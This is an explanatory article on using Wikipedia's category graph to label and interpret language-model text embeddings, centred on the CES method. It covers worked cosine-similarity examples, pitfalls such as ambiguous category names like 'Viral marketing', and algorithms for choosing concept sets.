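# Wikipedia's category graph as a source of concepts for explaining text representations

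## What is Wikipedia's category graph, and why use it to explain text representations?

A language model converts each text it receives into a vector, an ordered list of numbers called the text's representation or embedding. Search engines and classifiers compare these vectors to determine whether two texts are about the same thing. They do this well, but a person can't tell what a text is about by looking at the several hundred decimal numbers in its vector.

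Wikipedia's categories can help people interpret the vectors a model produces for text. Volunteer editors have sorted the encyclopedia's articles into more than two million named categories, such as "Infectious diseases" and "Operas", and linked the categories to one another in a graph. Because a category's name is a short text, the model can turn it into a vector too. If a sentence's vector lies close to the vector for "Infectious diseases", that suggests the model represents the sentence as related to disease. *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization* (Simhi and Markovitch, 2022) uses this idea in a method called Conceptualizing Embedding Spaces (CES), which describes a text vector by its similarity to each of a chosen set of categories.

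### Why the numbers resist reading

"Close" usually means a high cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, one multiplies each number in one vector by the matching number in the other, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

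Suppose a toy model has only three dimensions. It gives the sentence "Flu is spreading through the schools" the vector (3, 4, 0), the name "Infectious diseases" the vector (4, 3, 0), and the name "Operas" the vector (4, 0, 3). Each vector has length 5, so the cosine similarity between any two is their dot product divided by 25. The sentence's similarity is (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96 with "Infectious diseases" and 12 / 25 = 0.48 with "Operas". The sentence is therefore much closer to "Infectious diseases".

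The first number alone can't distinguish the two category names, since it is 4 for both. The individual numbers also depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the whole space by 45 degrees in the plane of its first two dimensions, the sentence becomes roughly (−0.71, 4.95, 0) and "Infectious diseases" becomes (0.71, 4.95, 0). Their first numbers now have opposite signs, but their similarity is still 0.96. The rotation leaves the similarity of every other pair of vectors unchanged too, so the axes are arbitrary as far as cosine similarity is concerned. Real networks contain some operations that treat each dimension separately, so a dimension may happen to have a meaning we can interpret, but nothing guarantees it.

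Most of Simhi and Markovitch's experiments use a sentence model that produces 768-dimensional vectors and is derived from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. Other researchers had tried to make such dimensions readable by training new models, which leaves the original model unexplained, or by rotating the space in the hope that the new axes would make more sense. CES leaves the axes unchanged and compares the whole vector with named reference points to find which are near it, so it needs a large supply of them.

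### Articles, categories and the links between them

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with links between them. In Wikipedia's category graph, the points are categories, and each category links to its subcategories. Articles belong to these categories. Under Wikipedia's categorization guideline, editors should put an article in the most specific category that fits. For example, Paris goes in "Cities in France" but not in "Populated places in France", because the broader category already contains "Cities in France".

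A category in Wikipedia's graph can have several parents, which makes the graph harder to work with than a tree. "British writers" belongs under both "Writers by nationality" and "British people in arts occupations". Editors have divided "Albums" by artist, date and genre at once. In *Wikipedia Knowledge Graph for Explainable AI*, Sarker, Schwartz and colleagues counted five parents for "Beer", 42 for "City" and 114 for "Fish". The count for "Fish" is hard to reconcile with the guideline that editors should choose the most specific parents possible.

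The guideline puts a single category, "Contents", above all the others. Researchers tend to start lower, at "Main topic classifications", whose subcategories are broad subjects such as "Mathematics" and "Health". Sarker and colleagues use it as their root and follow the links downward from there. A category's depth is the number of links on the shortest path to it from the root. "Health" is at depth 1, and "Public health" is at depth 2.

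The guideline also distinguishes set categories from topic categories. A set category lists things of one kind and usually has a plural name, such as "Operas", which contains articles about particular operas. A topic category collects articles related to a subject and usually has a singular name, such as "Opera", which covers everything to do with the art form. Editors sometimes merge the two for convenience, as in "Voivodeships of Poland", which contains articles about individual voivodeships (Polish provinces) and about voivodeships in general.

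Every city in France is a populated place in France, so the link between those two categories is an is-a link, meaning that everything in the lower category also belongs to the upper one. The guideline makes this the rule for subcategories, but its own example continues from "Populated places in France" to "Geography of France", which is a subject rather than a kind of place. A program that treats every link as an is-a link will make mistakes at links like this one. The graph also contains links that are simply wrong and, although the guideline forbids them, chains that loop back on themselves.

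A topic category works well as a label for a text, however. The category "London" describes an article on the London Underground well, even though the name does not refer to a type of thing.

### How large the graph is

Wikipedia editors use some categories to keep track of their own work rather than to describe an article's subject. Most of these categories come from templates, which are ready-made blocks of text that editors insert in pages. The site hides many of these categories from readers, but the downloadable copies of Wikipedia, known as dumps, still include them. For example, Netzschleuder's *wiki_categories* (2020), a data set of articles and their categories that now draws on the dumps of 1 October 2026, includes "Articles with short description". Anyone who wants to use categories as explanations has to remove these first, because otherwise a sentence's representation may be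 explained by a category that has nothing to do with what the sentence is about.

The August 2022 dump of English Wikipedia contains 2.2 million categories, according to Heist and Paulheim's *CaLiGraph*, a database of facts that they extracted from Wikipedia's categories and lists. They classed 311,000 of these as serving maintenance or other non-encyclopedic purposes, because either no chain of links led down to them from "Main topic classifications" or their names contained "wikipedia", "lists", "template" or "stub". The rule is rough, since it also excludes legitimate categories that nobody has connected to the rest. It leaves about 1.9 million categories for 6.1 million articles.

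According to Wikipedia's statistics page, the English edition had 2.6 million categories by 2026. It had 7,184,429 articles in May of that year. The category total includes maintenance categories, so it is unclear how many of the 400,000 new categories a reader would recognize as concepts. The total also depends on how categories are counted. *An Automatic Text Classification Method Based on Hierarchical Taxonomies* (2026) describes a program that started at "Main topic classifications", requested the subcategories of each category in turn from Wikipedia's servers, and produced a graph of 1.5 million nodes.

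All of these figures are far too large for a readable explanation. Simhi and Markovitch use 768 categories as dimensions in most of their experiments and 3,467 when they compare models, but they usually show a reader only the three closest to the text.

### Earlier descriptions of texts by way of Wikipedia

Describing texts with Wikipedia is an older practice than the models it now helps to explain. *Computing Semantic Relatedness using Wikipedia-based Explicit Semantic Analysis* (Gabrilovich and Markovitch, 2007) represented a text as a vector with one dimension for each Wikipedia article. In Explicit Semantic Analysis (ESA), each word has a weight for every article, which is high if the word is frequent in that article and rare elsewhere. A text's vector combines the weights of its words. A news story about rising interest rates would have high values for articles on inflation and central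 banks, and values near zero for almost all others.

ESA measures how related two texts are by taking the cosine of their vectors. Gabrilovich and Markovitch compared these scores with people's judgments of how closely words or texts are related. The correlation (1 is a perfect match) rose from the previous best of 0.56 to 0.75 for single words, and from 0.60 to 0.72 for longer texts. They also pointed out that the model is easy to explain to users because each dimension corresponds to a Wikipedia article with a title.

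Modern language models use much shorter vectors, whose dimensions have no titles. Shaul Markovitch is an author of both ESA and CES, and CES, the later method, looks like an attempt to recover ESA's readable dimensions while keeping the language model's own vectors.

An intermediate step between the two was the move from articles to categories. In *Wikipedia as an Ontology for Describing Documents* (2008), Syed, Finin and Joshi wanted to show analysts on a team what their colleagues had been reading. Their program used a document as a search query, retrieved the ten most similar Wikipedia articles, and looked up the categories editors had assigned to them. It then described the document with the categories that came up most often. A second version also passed each category's score to its parents in rounds called pulses. At each pulse, the program divided the score by the number of links it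 was spreading along and by the pulse number, so the influence decreased with distance.

Spreading made the top category more general. For ten web documents on genetics, the top category was "Genetics" without any spreading, "Biology" after two pulses and "Nature" after three. For ten documents on antibiotics, it went from "Antibiotics" to "Medicine" to "Biology". Too many pulses can make the category too general. After three pulses, the top category for a CNN article on forecasting thunderstorms was "Main topic classifications", the root of the graph, which fits every document equally well. For ten Wikipedia articles related to organic farming, which had no category at the time, the top category went from "Agriculture" to "Skills" to "Knowledge".

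Syed and colleagues acknowledged that they judged these examples by eye. For a stricter test, they removed 100 random Wikipedia articles from their index and tried to recover the categories editors had given them. The version with two pulses nearly always did best on a measure that combines how many guesses were right with how many true categories were found. But they counted a guess as right if it was up to three levels above a true category, which favours a method that moves up the category graph.

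The program matched words without using a language model, so its categories described only the documents. Describing how a model represents a document requires similarities that come from the model, so CES uses those instead.

### The case for the category graph

Simhi and Markovitch acknowledge that any other knowledge graph (a large network of linked concepts) could replace Wikipedia's categories, and they list not having tried another as a limitation. The arguments for the category graph are therefore reasons for a choice made in advance, and each can be tested.

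One is that people understand the names. Sarker and colleagues write that the categories "embody humans' natural ways of thinking", though their experiments measured how well categories could tell groups of images apart, and whether people found them natural is another matter. The names are convenient for the model too. They are 4.25 words long on average in the graph that Simhi and Markovitch built, and the model can embed them as they stand. There is a catch here that I think is easy to miss

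Under Wikipedia's categorization guideline, the description on a category's page, not its name, defines what belongs in the category. CES uses only the name, so a reader and a model may agree on what the name means even though the category's contents differ slightly from that meaning.

Another argument for using the category graph is its breadth. Syed and colleagues called Wikipedia "broad and fairly comprehensive" when it had about two and a half million articles, and it now has nearly three times as many. But because Wikipedia is an encyclopedia, its breadth is in subjects. Under Wikipedia's guideline, editors should keep adjectives such as "famous" and "beautiful" out of category titles. Simhi and Markovitch tested CES only on sorting texts by topic, because their categories lacked the concepts needed for tasks like sentiment analysis, such as deciding whether a review is favourable.

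They count the graph's levels of generality as a major strength. One user may want to know only that a text concerns health, another that it concerns public health or a particular disease, and the same graph can serve both. The experiments with genetics and antibiotics somewhat support this. However, following a link upward gives a more general description only if the upper category is in fact broader.

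Wikipedia is also constantly updated. Syed and colleagues contrasted it with the official classification of computer science topics, which they thought always seemed out of date even though experts revise it from time to time. But explanations use a fixed copy of Wikipedia, not the live site. Simhi and Markovitch used a 2020 dump, and building the graph from it took several days and up to 100 gigabytes of memory. New categories can appear in explanations only after someone rebuilds the graph, and even then the name of a new virus is of little use if the model's training ended before the virus appeared.

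The last reason to use Wikipedia is that it saves work. *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing*, the 2009 journal version of ESA, compared Wikipedia with WordNet, a dictionary-like database of limited size, and CYC, a project to write down common knowledge by hand at enormous effort. Wikipedia's volunteers had already done the equivalent work without pay. CES also saves work, since nobody has to collect and label example texts for each concept, and the model needs no further training. The remaining work is cleaning the category links. They aren't labeled to distinguish is-a links from looser ones, so Simhi and Markovitch had to compute a score for every link based on how similar a subcategory is to its siblings.

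## How is a text vector turned into a ranked list of categories?

CES needs a model that produces text vectors, a set of categories, and a short text to represent each category. Simhi and Markovitch write the model as a function *f*, which takes a text and returns its vector. CES uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it would also work on a model available only as an online service. The set of categories is *C*, usually a few hundred of Wikipedia's millions. A second function, τ (tau), gives each category *c* its text, τ(*c*), which in the simplest version is the category's name.

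The method then runs as follows:

1. Give the model the text for every category and store the results. These are the concept vectors, *f*(τ(*c*)).
2. Give the same model the text to explain, *t*, and take its vector, *f*(*t*).
3. Compute the similarity between *f*(*t*) and each concept vector.
4. Sort the categories by similarity and show the highest few.

Computing the concept vectors takes one run of the model per category, but this only has to be done once. Each new text then takes a single run and some arithmetic.

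Every vector has to come from the same layer of the same model. In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) put the same calculation partway through a model's layers, then briefly retrain only the later layers. Retraining the earlier layers would change the text vectors but not the stored concept vectors, so the similarities between them would no longer mean the same thing.

Comparing a text with a list of names is also a common way to classify texts without training examples. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested 11 embedding models this way on 22 data sets, with at most 77 classes each. In most of Simhi and Markovitch's experiments, CES ranks 768 categories at a time, so there are many more chances for a badly named category to reach the top.

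### From a vector to a list

In the toy example about flu in schools, the sentence had the vector (3, 4, 0). Dividing each number by the vector's length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), which points the same way but has length 1. This is called normalising. The cosine similarity of two normalised vectors is just their dot product, since there are no lengths left to divide by. Suppose the concept set contains three categories, whose vectors also have length 1:

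| Category | Concept vector | Similarity to (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| Schools | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48 |
| Volcanoes | (0, 0, 1) | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

If we stack the three concept vectors as the rows of a matrix, a single multiplication gives all three scores:

```
| 0.8  0.6  0   |   | 0.6 |   | 0.96 |
| 0    0.6  0.8 | × | 0.8 | = | 0.48 |
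| 0    0    1   |   | 0   |   | 0    |
```

With *n* categories and *k* dimensions, the matrix *M* has *n* rows and *k* columns, and CES computes *M* × *f*(*t*). Simhi and Markovitch usually choose as many categories as dimensions, which makes *M* square.

Each column of *M* holds the similarity of one axis to each category. The second column is (0.6, 0.6, 0), so the second axis is equally close to "Infectious diseases" and "Schools", and neither name would be a good label for it.

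Normalising matters more for the concept vectors than for the text vector. With the original text vector (3, 4, 0), the scores would be 4.8, 2.4 and 0, and the categories would stay in the same order. But if the vector for "Schools" were ten times as long, (0, 6, 8), its dot product with the normalised text vector would be 4.8, and it would rank above "Infectious diseases" only because its vector is longer. Bidusa and Markovitch normalise only the concept vectors inside the model, and divide by the length of the text vector when showing the similarities to a person.

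A ranked list leaves out how far apart the scores are. "Schools" comes second here with half the score of the top category, but it would also come second with a score of 0.95. Some category always comes first, even if it matches the text poorly. If the concept set lacked "Infectious diseases", the toy sentence would appear to be mainly about schools.

Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) give a real example of this from image models in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*. They grouped classes of images by the similarity of their vectors, then named each group after the closest available entry in WordNet. One group contained birds and deer but was named "avifaunal", meaning relating to birds. Their method never uses a name twice, so a better one may already have gone to another group.

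It is also unclear whether a score of 0.48 means that the sentence is about schools. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, argue that different people may interpret the same similarity score differently, and favor vectors of yes/no answers to questions like "Is it about health?". This seems plausible, though they don't test it on readers. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, point out that a similarity score mixes several things, because two texts may mean the same, concern related subjects, or merely share words. For CES, a related subject is a good reason for a match, but shared words are not.

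### The text that stands for a category

Using only a category's name takes the least work, and Simhi and Markovitch do this in nearly all their experiments. But the names average only 4.25 words, so they give the model little context. The model was also trained on sentences, so a short phrase may be an unusual input for it.

They therefore tried a longer text of the form "X such as Y and Z", where X is the category's name and Y and Z are the names of two of its subcategories. For example, the text for "Viruses" might be "Viruses such as Animal viruses and Plant viruses". This is a longer noun phrase, though they describe it as a full sentence. They use the two subcategories that share the most parents with their siblings. These are typical of the category, which is useful, but other subcategories might better clear up an ambiguous name.

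"Such as" also assumes an is-a link. It works for a set category like "Operas", but for the topic category "Opera" it could produce "Opera such as Opera houses and Opera singers", which makes no sense. A model that responds mainly to the subject of a text might still handle this well enough.

Simhi and Markovitch compared the two versions on seven data sets of documents sorted by topic. For each data set, they trained one classifier on the model's original vectors and another on the CES scores, and measured how often the two agreed. With bare names, agreement ranged from 0.61 to 0.96. Adding the subcategories changed it by at most 0.01 on any data set, which is no more than the usual variation between repeated runs.

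This is weaker evidence for the bare name than it seems, because the classifier receives only a score for each category, without the category's name. Suppose the longer text moved "Viral marketing" from fifth place to five-hundredth for documents about viruses. A classifier trained on the new scores could rely on other categories, and its answers might hardly change, but a person shown only the top five would notice immediately. The test shows that both versions preserve about the same amount of information about topics, but not whether the longer text made the top-ranked names more or less sensible.

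#### Definitions

Bidusa and Markovitch note that a category's text could also be a definition or a collection of related texts. Definitions could come, for example, from the descriptions on Wikipedia's category pages.

Work on other tasks suggests that definitions could help. *Using Sentences as Semantic Representations in Large Scale Zero-Shot Learning* (2020) found that adding one descriptive sentence to each class name substantially improved the recognition of kinds of objects in images when the model had seen no labelled examples of them. *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2026) describes a system in which a large language model writes a definition for each class of text. It also writes "boundary rules" for telling related classes apart, because the definitions alone may not separate them.

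Boundary rules would be hard to use in CES. A language model can follow a rule given in its instructions, but CES only measures how close vectors are. Adding "this category is not about viruses" to the text for "Viral marketing" might well move its vector towards viruses.

#### Member articles

Another option is to ignore a category's name and build the concept vector from its articles. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Joint Embeddings of Hierarchical Categories and Entities*, found that a category's contents can be a good guide to its meaning. They trained vectors for Wikipedia's articles and categories together, so that each category's vector depended on the articles under it. They assigned 450 articles to 15 categories by choosing the closest category vector. The resulting groups scored 0.91 for purity, a measure of how well they match the correct groups, where 1 is perfect, compared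 with 0.69 for the better of two baselines using word vectors.

Names of more than one word were especially difficult for those baselines. As Li and colleagues point out, a hot dog is very different from a dog. A modern sentence model processes the words of a phrase together, so the advantage of their category vectors over names would probably be smaller today. Their vectors also belong to a newly trained model, so they can't be used to explain an existing one.

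Averaging avoids that problem. One can run the original model *f* on each article in a category and average the vectors, and the mean is in the same space as the text vector. Idahl, Khosla and Anand (2019), in *Finding Interpretable Concept Spaces in Node Embeddings using Knowledge Bases*, tried this with vectors computed from the hyperlinks between Wikipedia articles. For Albert Einstein, all the concepts that applied ranked above those that did not, but their scores differed only slightly. For Donald Trump, one ranking put "Leaders of organizations" first, which is true of him, but the database used to check the answers did not list him there.

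A sentence can be closer to a category's average vector than to any article in the category. Suppose a category contains two articles, with vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their similarities to the flu sentence are 0.6 and 0.8, but the normalised average, about (0.71, 0.71, 0), has a similarity of 0.99.

A more serious problem is that the reader still sees only the category's name. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, mentions a category called "budget" that includes check stubs and requests for campaign contributions. A concept vector built from those documents might lie close to the vector of a fundraising letter. The match would be correct given the category's contents, but a reader who saw "Budget" at the top of the list would get the wrong idea about the letter.

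The audit compares three kinds of instructions for language models: category names alone, dictionary definitions, and definitions based on what the categories contain. A similar comparison for CES, with readers judging the resulting lists, would be useful because Simhi and Markovitch tested only the two versions built from names.

### Why "Viral marketing" matches a sentence about a virus

One of Simhi and Markovitch's test sentences comes from a CNN article: "This is now a very contagious virus". When CES ranks all 3,467 categories at depth 3, the top five are "Viruses", "Infectious diseases", "Disease outbreaks", "Vaccination" and "Viral marketing". The first four make sense, but the sentence has nothing to do with viral marketing, which is advertising that people pass on to one another.

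This could happen in two ways. The name may be misleading, because "viral" can refer to viruses or to anything that spreads quickly between people, and the vector for "Viral marketing" may reflect the medical sense too strongly. In that case, the model might represent viral marketing well when a text describes it clearly, and the error would come from using two words to stand for it. Alternatively, the model may place the two subjects close together however they are described, which would be a fact about the model of the kind CES is supposed to reveal.

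The output is the same in both cases because it contains only one score for the category. Suppose the virus sentence has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the name "Viral marketing" has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), giving a similarity of 0.96. We then replace the name with a description, such as "advertisements that customers forward to their friends". If the description's vector is (0, 0.6, 0.8), the similarity falls to 0.48, and the name was misleading. If its vector is also (0.8, 0.6, 0), the model places the two subjects together.

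Changing the sentence as well as the name makes the test more informative. "This illness now passes very easily between people" has roughly the same meaning as the CNN sentence but doesn't contain "virus". That leaves four pairs to compare, and each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Virus sentence and name | Virus sentence and description | Illness sentence and name | Illness sentence and description |
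|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name's vector reflects the medical sense | High | Low | High | Low |
| "Virus" and "viral" match as words | High | Low | Low | Low |
| The model places the subjects together | High | High | High | High |

The first two rows are both problems with the name, and a better text for the category would fix either. The third is not.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used a similar design to study neurons in language models. They compared sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as "bank" for a lender and for a riverside, with sentences that use different words for the same meaning. Across nine models, neuron activity was more similar when the word was the same. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for different words. But they measured neurons at the ambiguous word,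 and a vector for a whole sentence may behave differently. The result also may not apply to "virus" and "viral", which are different words.

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whole-text vectors using sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many of the original's words but means something else. A model passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. For example, the three texts could be "viral marketing", "advertisements that customers forward to their friends" and "viral infection".

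Two recent models trained to measure similarity were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a named person or thing. They did much worse on some harder sets, where the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. Among the harder sets, they did best when the main object changed. "Viral marketing" and "viral infection" differ in this way, so a current model might handle this pair well, but Simhi and Markovitch's model is older and smaller.

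Any rewording changes a vector somewhat, so one should also reword "Infectious diseases" as a control and check how far it moves in the ranking. Several descriptions of viral marketing would be better than one. It would also help to repeat the test with concept sets of different sizes. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026), a study of how classifiers respond to unfamiliar class names, found that testing with only one number of candidates can misrepresent the effect.

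Another approach is to split the similarity score into contributions from pairs of words. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) describes a way to do this so that the contributions add up to the score. If the pair "virus" and "viral" contributed most of it, that would point to the name as the main source of the score. The exact version requires changing the model and retraining it, so it explains a slightly different model. For a sentence model based on a compressed RoBERTa, like the one Simhi and Markovitch used, the change lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.863 to 0.857. Opitz and colleagues note that an approximate version works on unmodified models.

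A few word pairs may not explain much of the score, however. In the best model Möller and colleagues tested, the top 5% of pairs accounted for 77% of the score on average, but this varied widely between sentences. They needed at least 78% of the pairs to explain the score reliably. They also acknowledge that the method shows which pairs matter but not why. A large contribution from "virus" and "viral" could come from their shared spelling or from the idea of something spreading.

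That last possibility also complicates the test with descriptions. Viral marketing got its name because it spreads from person to person like an infection, so the two subjects do have something in common, and a model that places them fairly close is not necessarily wrong. A description that avoids any hint of spreading would leave out the main feature of viral marketing.

Simhi and Markovitch don't report such a test, so the cause of the match is unknown. The name seems the more likely explanation. The other four categories in the top five are all medical, and if the model placed advertising in general near disease, one might expect a second marketing category in the top five.

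Ambiguous names can't explain every strange result, though. When CES ranks only the 37 categories at depth 1, the virus sentence is closest to "Mass media", followed by "People" and then "Health". "Mass media" isn't ambiguous. Perhaps the sentence's vector reflects its news-report style as well as its topic. With another sentence model, SBERT, and a concept set selected to suit the article, "Criminal procedure" comes fifth, although no obvious reading of that name connects it to a virus.

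### Names that depend on the rest of the graph

Editors choose category names for people browsing Wikipedia, who can see the categories above and below. CES uses each name without that context. In one list of concepts that Bidusa and Markovitch selected automatically, "Ministries" appears shortly after "Government" and evidently means government departments. On its own, it could just as well mean the work of churches, and the same list includes "National churches". The list also contains "Style", which could refer to art, clothing or writing.

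A similar problem may explain an odd match for "FC Barcelona". Among the depth-3 categories, Simhi and Markovitch's main model ranks "Teams" first, "Sport by city" second and "Saints" third. "Saints" is a religious category in Wikipedia, but several sports teams are known as the Saints, and the model received only the one word. The test with descriptions could also be used to check this guess, by replacing "Saints" with "holy people venerated by a church".

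One remedy is to add the parent's name, as in "Ministries (government)", whereas the "such as" text uses only what is below the category in the graph. But this requires choosing a parent, and Sarker and colleagues counted 114 for "Fish". Li and colleagues dealt with a related problem by using all the categories above an article and giving the nearer ones more weight. That works for training vectors, but a text that listed every parent of "Fish" would hardly be about fish. Adding the same parent to the names of sibling categories would also make their vectors more alike, and so harder to tell apart.

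Many category names have the form "X by Y", such as "Sport by year", "Theatre by city" and "Dairy by country". Editors use these categories to divide a large subject into smaller groups. The word after "by" is the criterion they sort by, and it usually has no bearing on what a text is about. A report of a football match, for example, is about sport but not about years. Bidusa and Markovitch's lists also include "Categories by organization" and "Categories by religion", which hardly name a concept.

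Sometimes a formula produces a sensible explanation by accident. For the sentence "The search for life on Mars and ocean worlds in our solar system", Simhi and Markovitch's main model ranks "Discoveries by astronomer" third, and two other models rank it second and fourth. The name means "discoveries, sorted by the astronomer who made them", but most readers will probably take it to mean "discoveries made by an astronomer". The models' vectors may well reflect that meaning too, which would explain why the category seems to fit the sentence.

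Removing the "by" phrase from a category's name doesn't always help. "Sport by year" would become "Sport", which duplicates a broader category, and "Categories by organization" would become "Categories". Deleting every name that contains "by" would also remove categories like "Paintings by Claude Monet", which uses the word in its ordinary sense and describes its articles well. A program would have to check whether the words after "by" give a way of sorting, such as year or astronomer, or name a particular person.

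## How are a few hundred categories chosen from millions?

CES can describe a text only with the categories in its concept set. If the set contains "Health" but nothing more specific, a sentence about flu and a sentence about dentistry may both be closest to "Health", even if the model represents them quite differently. The usual set contains 768 of English Wikipedia's 2.6 million categories, or about one in 3,400, so the descriptions depend heavily on which categories are chosen.

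Using every category would probably make the lists of closest categories worse, though it would be possible, since the model has to process each name only once. The three closest categories to a sentence about flu might be flu outbreaks in three different years, and the reader would see no broader category.

Having more categories than the model has dimensions also adds little mathematically. In the three-dimensional example with "Infectious diseases", "Schools" and "Volcanoes", the flu sentence scored 0.96, 0.48 and 0. A fourth category with the vector (1, 0, 0) would give the reader another name but no new information about the sentence's vector, because its score can be calculated from the other three. The category's vector equals 1.25 × (Infectious diseases − Schools + 0.8 × Volcanoes), so its score is 1.25 × (0.96 − 0.48 + 0.8 × 0) = 0.6.

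A set of 768 scores is enough to recover the direction of a 768-dimensional vector, provided that no concept vector is a linear combination of the others. With only 100 categories, some information is lost. This argument helps to set the number of categories but not to choose them, because any 768 linearly independent categories would work, even if readers found none of them useful.

### Taking every category at one depth

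The simplest choice is to take all the categories at a given depth. Simhi and Markovitch's graph has 37 at depth 1, 706 at depth 2 and 3,467 at depth 3. Anyone with the same copy of the graph gets the same set, whatever model or text they want to explain. The drawback is that the size of the set jumps sharply between depths, so it can't be matched exactly to an embedding with, for example, the common size of 768 dimensions.

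Going deeper usually gives more specific descriptions. The description of the sentence about a contagious virus changed from "Mass media" at depth 1 to mostly medical categories at depth 3. But depth 3 also added "Viral marketing" to the available categories, which introduced an error.

Simhi and Markovitch make the same comparison for their sentences about the search for life on Mars and about bias in AI systems. Finer categories describe the Mars sentence better, because "Discoveries by astronomer" is much closer to its subject than a heading like "Science". The AI sentence is harder to describe because it concerns both software and unfairness. One level of the graph may have a precise category for the software but only a loosely related one for the unfairness. Moving down a level can then make one part of the description more precise and the other less accurate.

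Depth is also a poor measure of how specific a category is. "Viruses", "Saints" and "Sport by city" are all at depth 3, although their levels of detail are very different. Depth is the length of the shortest path from the root, so a single link from a broad category is enough to put a narrow one near the top.

The top of the graph changes too. An undated copy of the page for Wikipedia's main topic classifications lists 33 subcategories, while Simhi and Markovitch's graph has 37. Editors use these topics to organise outlines, portals and other navigation aids, so they may rearrange them for reasons unrelated to language models. If they moved one main topic below another, many of the categories under it would drop a level too, without changing in meaning.

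### Adding detail where the texts need it

A user who wants to explain medical articles needs many categories for diseases and few for sport. Simhi and Markovitch therefore offer a second method, selective refinement, which starts with broad categories and adds detail where a sample of texts calls for it. The user supplies the sample and the number of concepts wanted. The algorithm then works as follows:

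1. Start with the categories at depth 1.
2. Project the sample texts into the current concept space, which means computing each text's similarity to each concept.
3. Find the concept with the most weight across the sample.
4. Expand that concept by adding its best subcategories to the set.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the set reaches the size wanted.

Many links in the graph are wrong or join categories that are only loosely related, so it is important to keep only the best subcategories. One way to rank them is by the siblings score, which measures how similar a subcategory is to the others under the same parent.

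This invented example has four starting concepts and a target of eight. The three texts in the sample are about flu in schools, a hospital without enough beds, and a footballer with a knee injury. A concept's weight is its average similarity to the three texts.

| Concept | Flu | Hospital | Footballer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Sports | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
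| Education | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mathematics | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first round, "Health" has the most weight. Suppose its two best subcategories are "Diseases" and "Public health". Adding them brings the set to six, and the algorithm projects the texts again:

| New concept | Flu | Hospital | Footballer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Public health | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

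In the second round, "Health" is still the heaviest at 0.7, but it has already been expanded, so the algorithm expands "Diseases" next. If its two best subcategories are "Infectious diseases" and "Sports injuries", adding them brings the set to eight concepts and the algorithm stops. The flu text can now have a precise description, but a text about tennis can get nothing more specific than "Sports", because that category had too little weight in the sample to be expanded.

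The user can also drop each parent after expanding it. In the example, that would remove "Health" and "Diseases", leaving six concepts and room for another round. Dropping parents prevents a list from containing both "Diseases" and "Infectious diseases", which overlap. But the subcategories may not cover everything their parent did. Without "Health" and "Diseases", the closest concepts for a text about diabetes would be "Public health" and "Infectious diseases", and neither fits well.

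If the sample texts have labels, such as "medicine" and "law", the algorithm can include an entropy term, which measures how evenly a concept's weight is spread over the labels. If a share *p* of the weight comes from medical texts and the rest from legal ones, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). This is 1 when both labels contribute equally and 0 when all the weight comes from one. "Government" might have high entropy, since hospitals and courts both involve it. It would then do little to separate the two labels, but its subcategories on health policy and on the courts might separate them well.

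### Looking for concepts that tell texts apart

Bidusa and Markovitch use the spread of a concept's scores to guide their search, and they need no labels for this. For a corpus of *m* texts, let *s*₁ to *s*ₘ be the texts' similarities to a concept, and let *s̄* be the average. The concept's variance is the average squared distance from *s̄*:

```
variance = ((s₁ − s̄)² + (s₂ − s̄)² + ... + (sₘ − s̄)²) / m
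```

A concept equally close to every text has a variance of 0 and can't distinguish them. A subcategory's variance gain is its variance minus its parent's, so the gain is positive when the subcategory separates the texts better than the parent does.

Take a corpus of two restaurant reviews and two football reports, with invented scores for "Culture" and two categories below it:

| Concept | Review 1 | Review 2 | Report 1 | Report 2 | Average | Variance |
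|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Food and drink | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Museums | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The search starts with a high threshold and adds only subcategories whose variance gain exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, it adds "Food and drink", which has a gain of 0.09, but not "Museums", which has a gain of 0.01.

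The program deals first with the concept whose qualifying subcategories have the highest average gain. It adds all of those subcategories to the set and to the queue, so that it can search their own subcategories later. If the queue is empty and the set is still too small, the program lowers the threshold and searches again from every concept it has chosen. It checks the size of the set only when the queue is empty, so it can end up with too many concepts. If it does, it removes the ones it added last.

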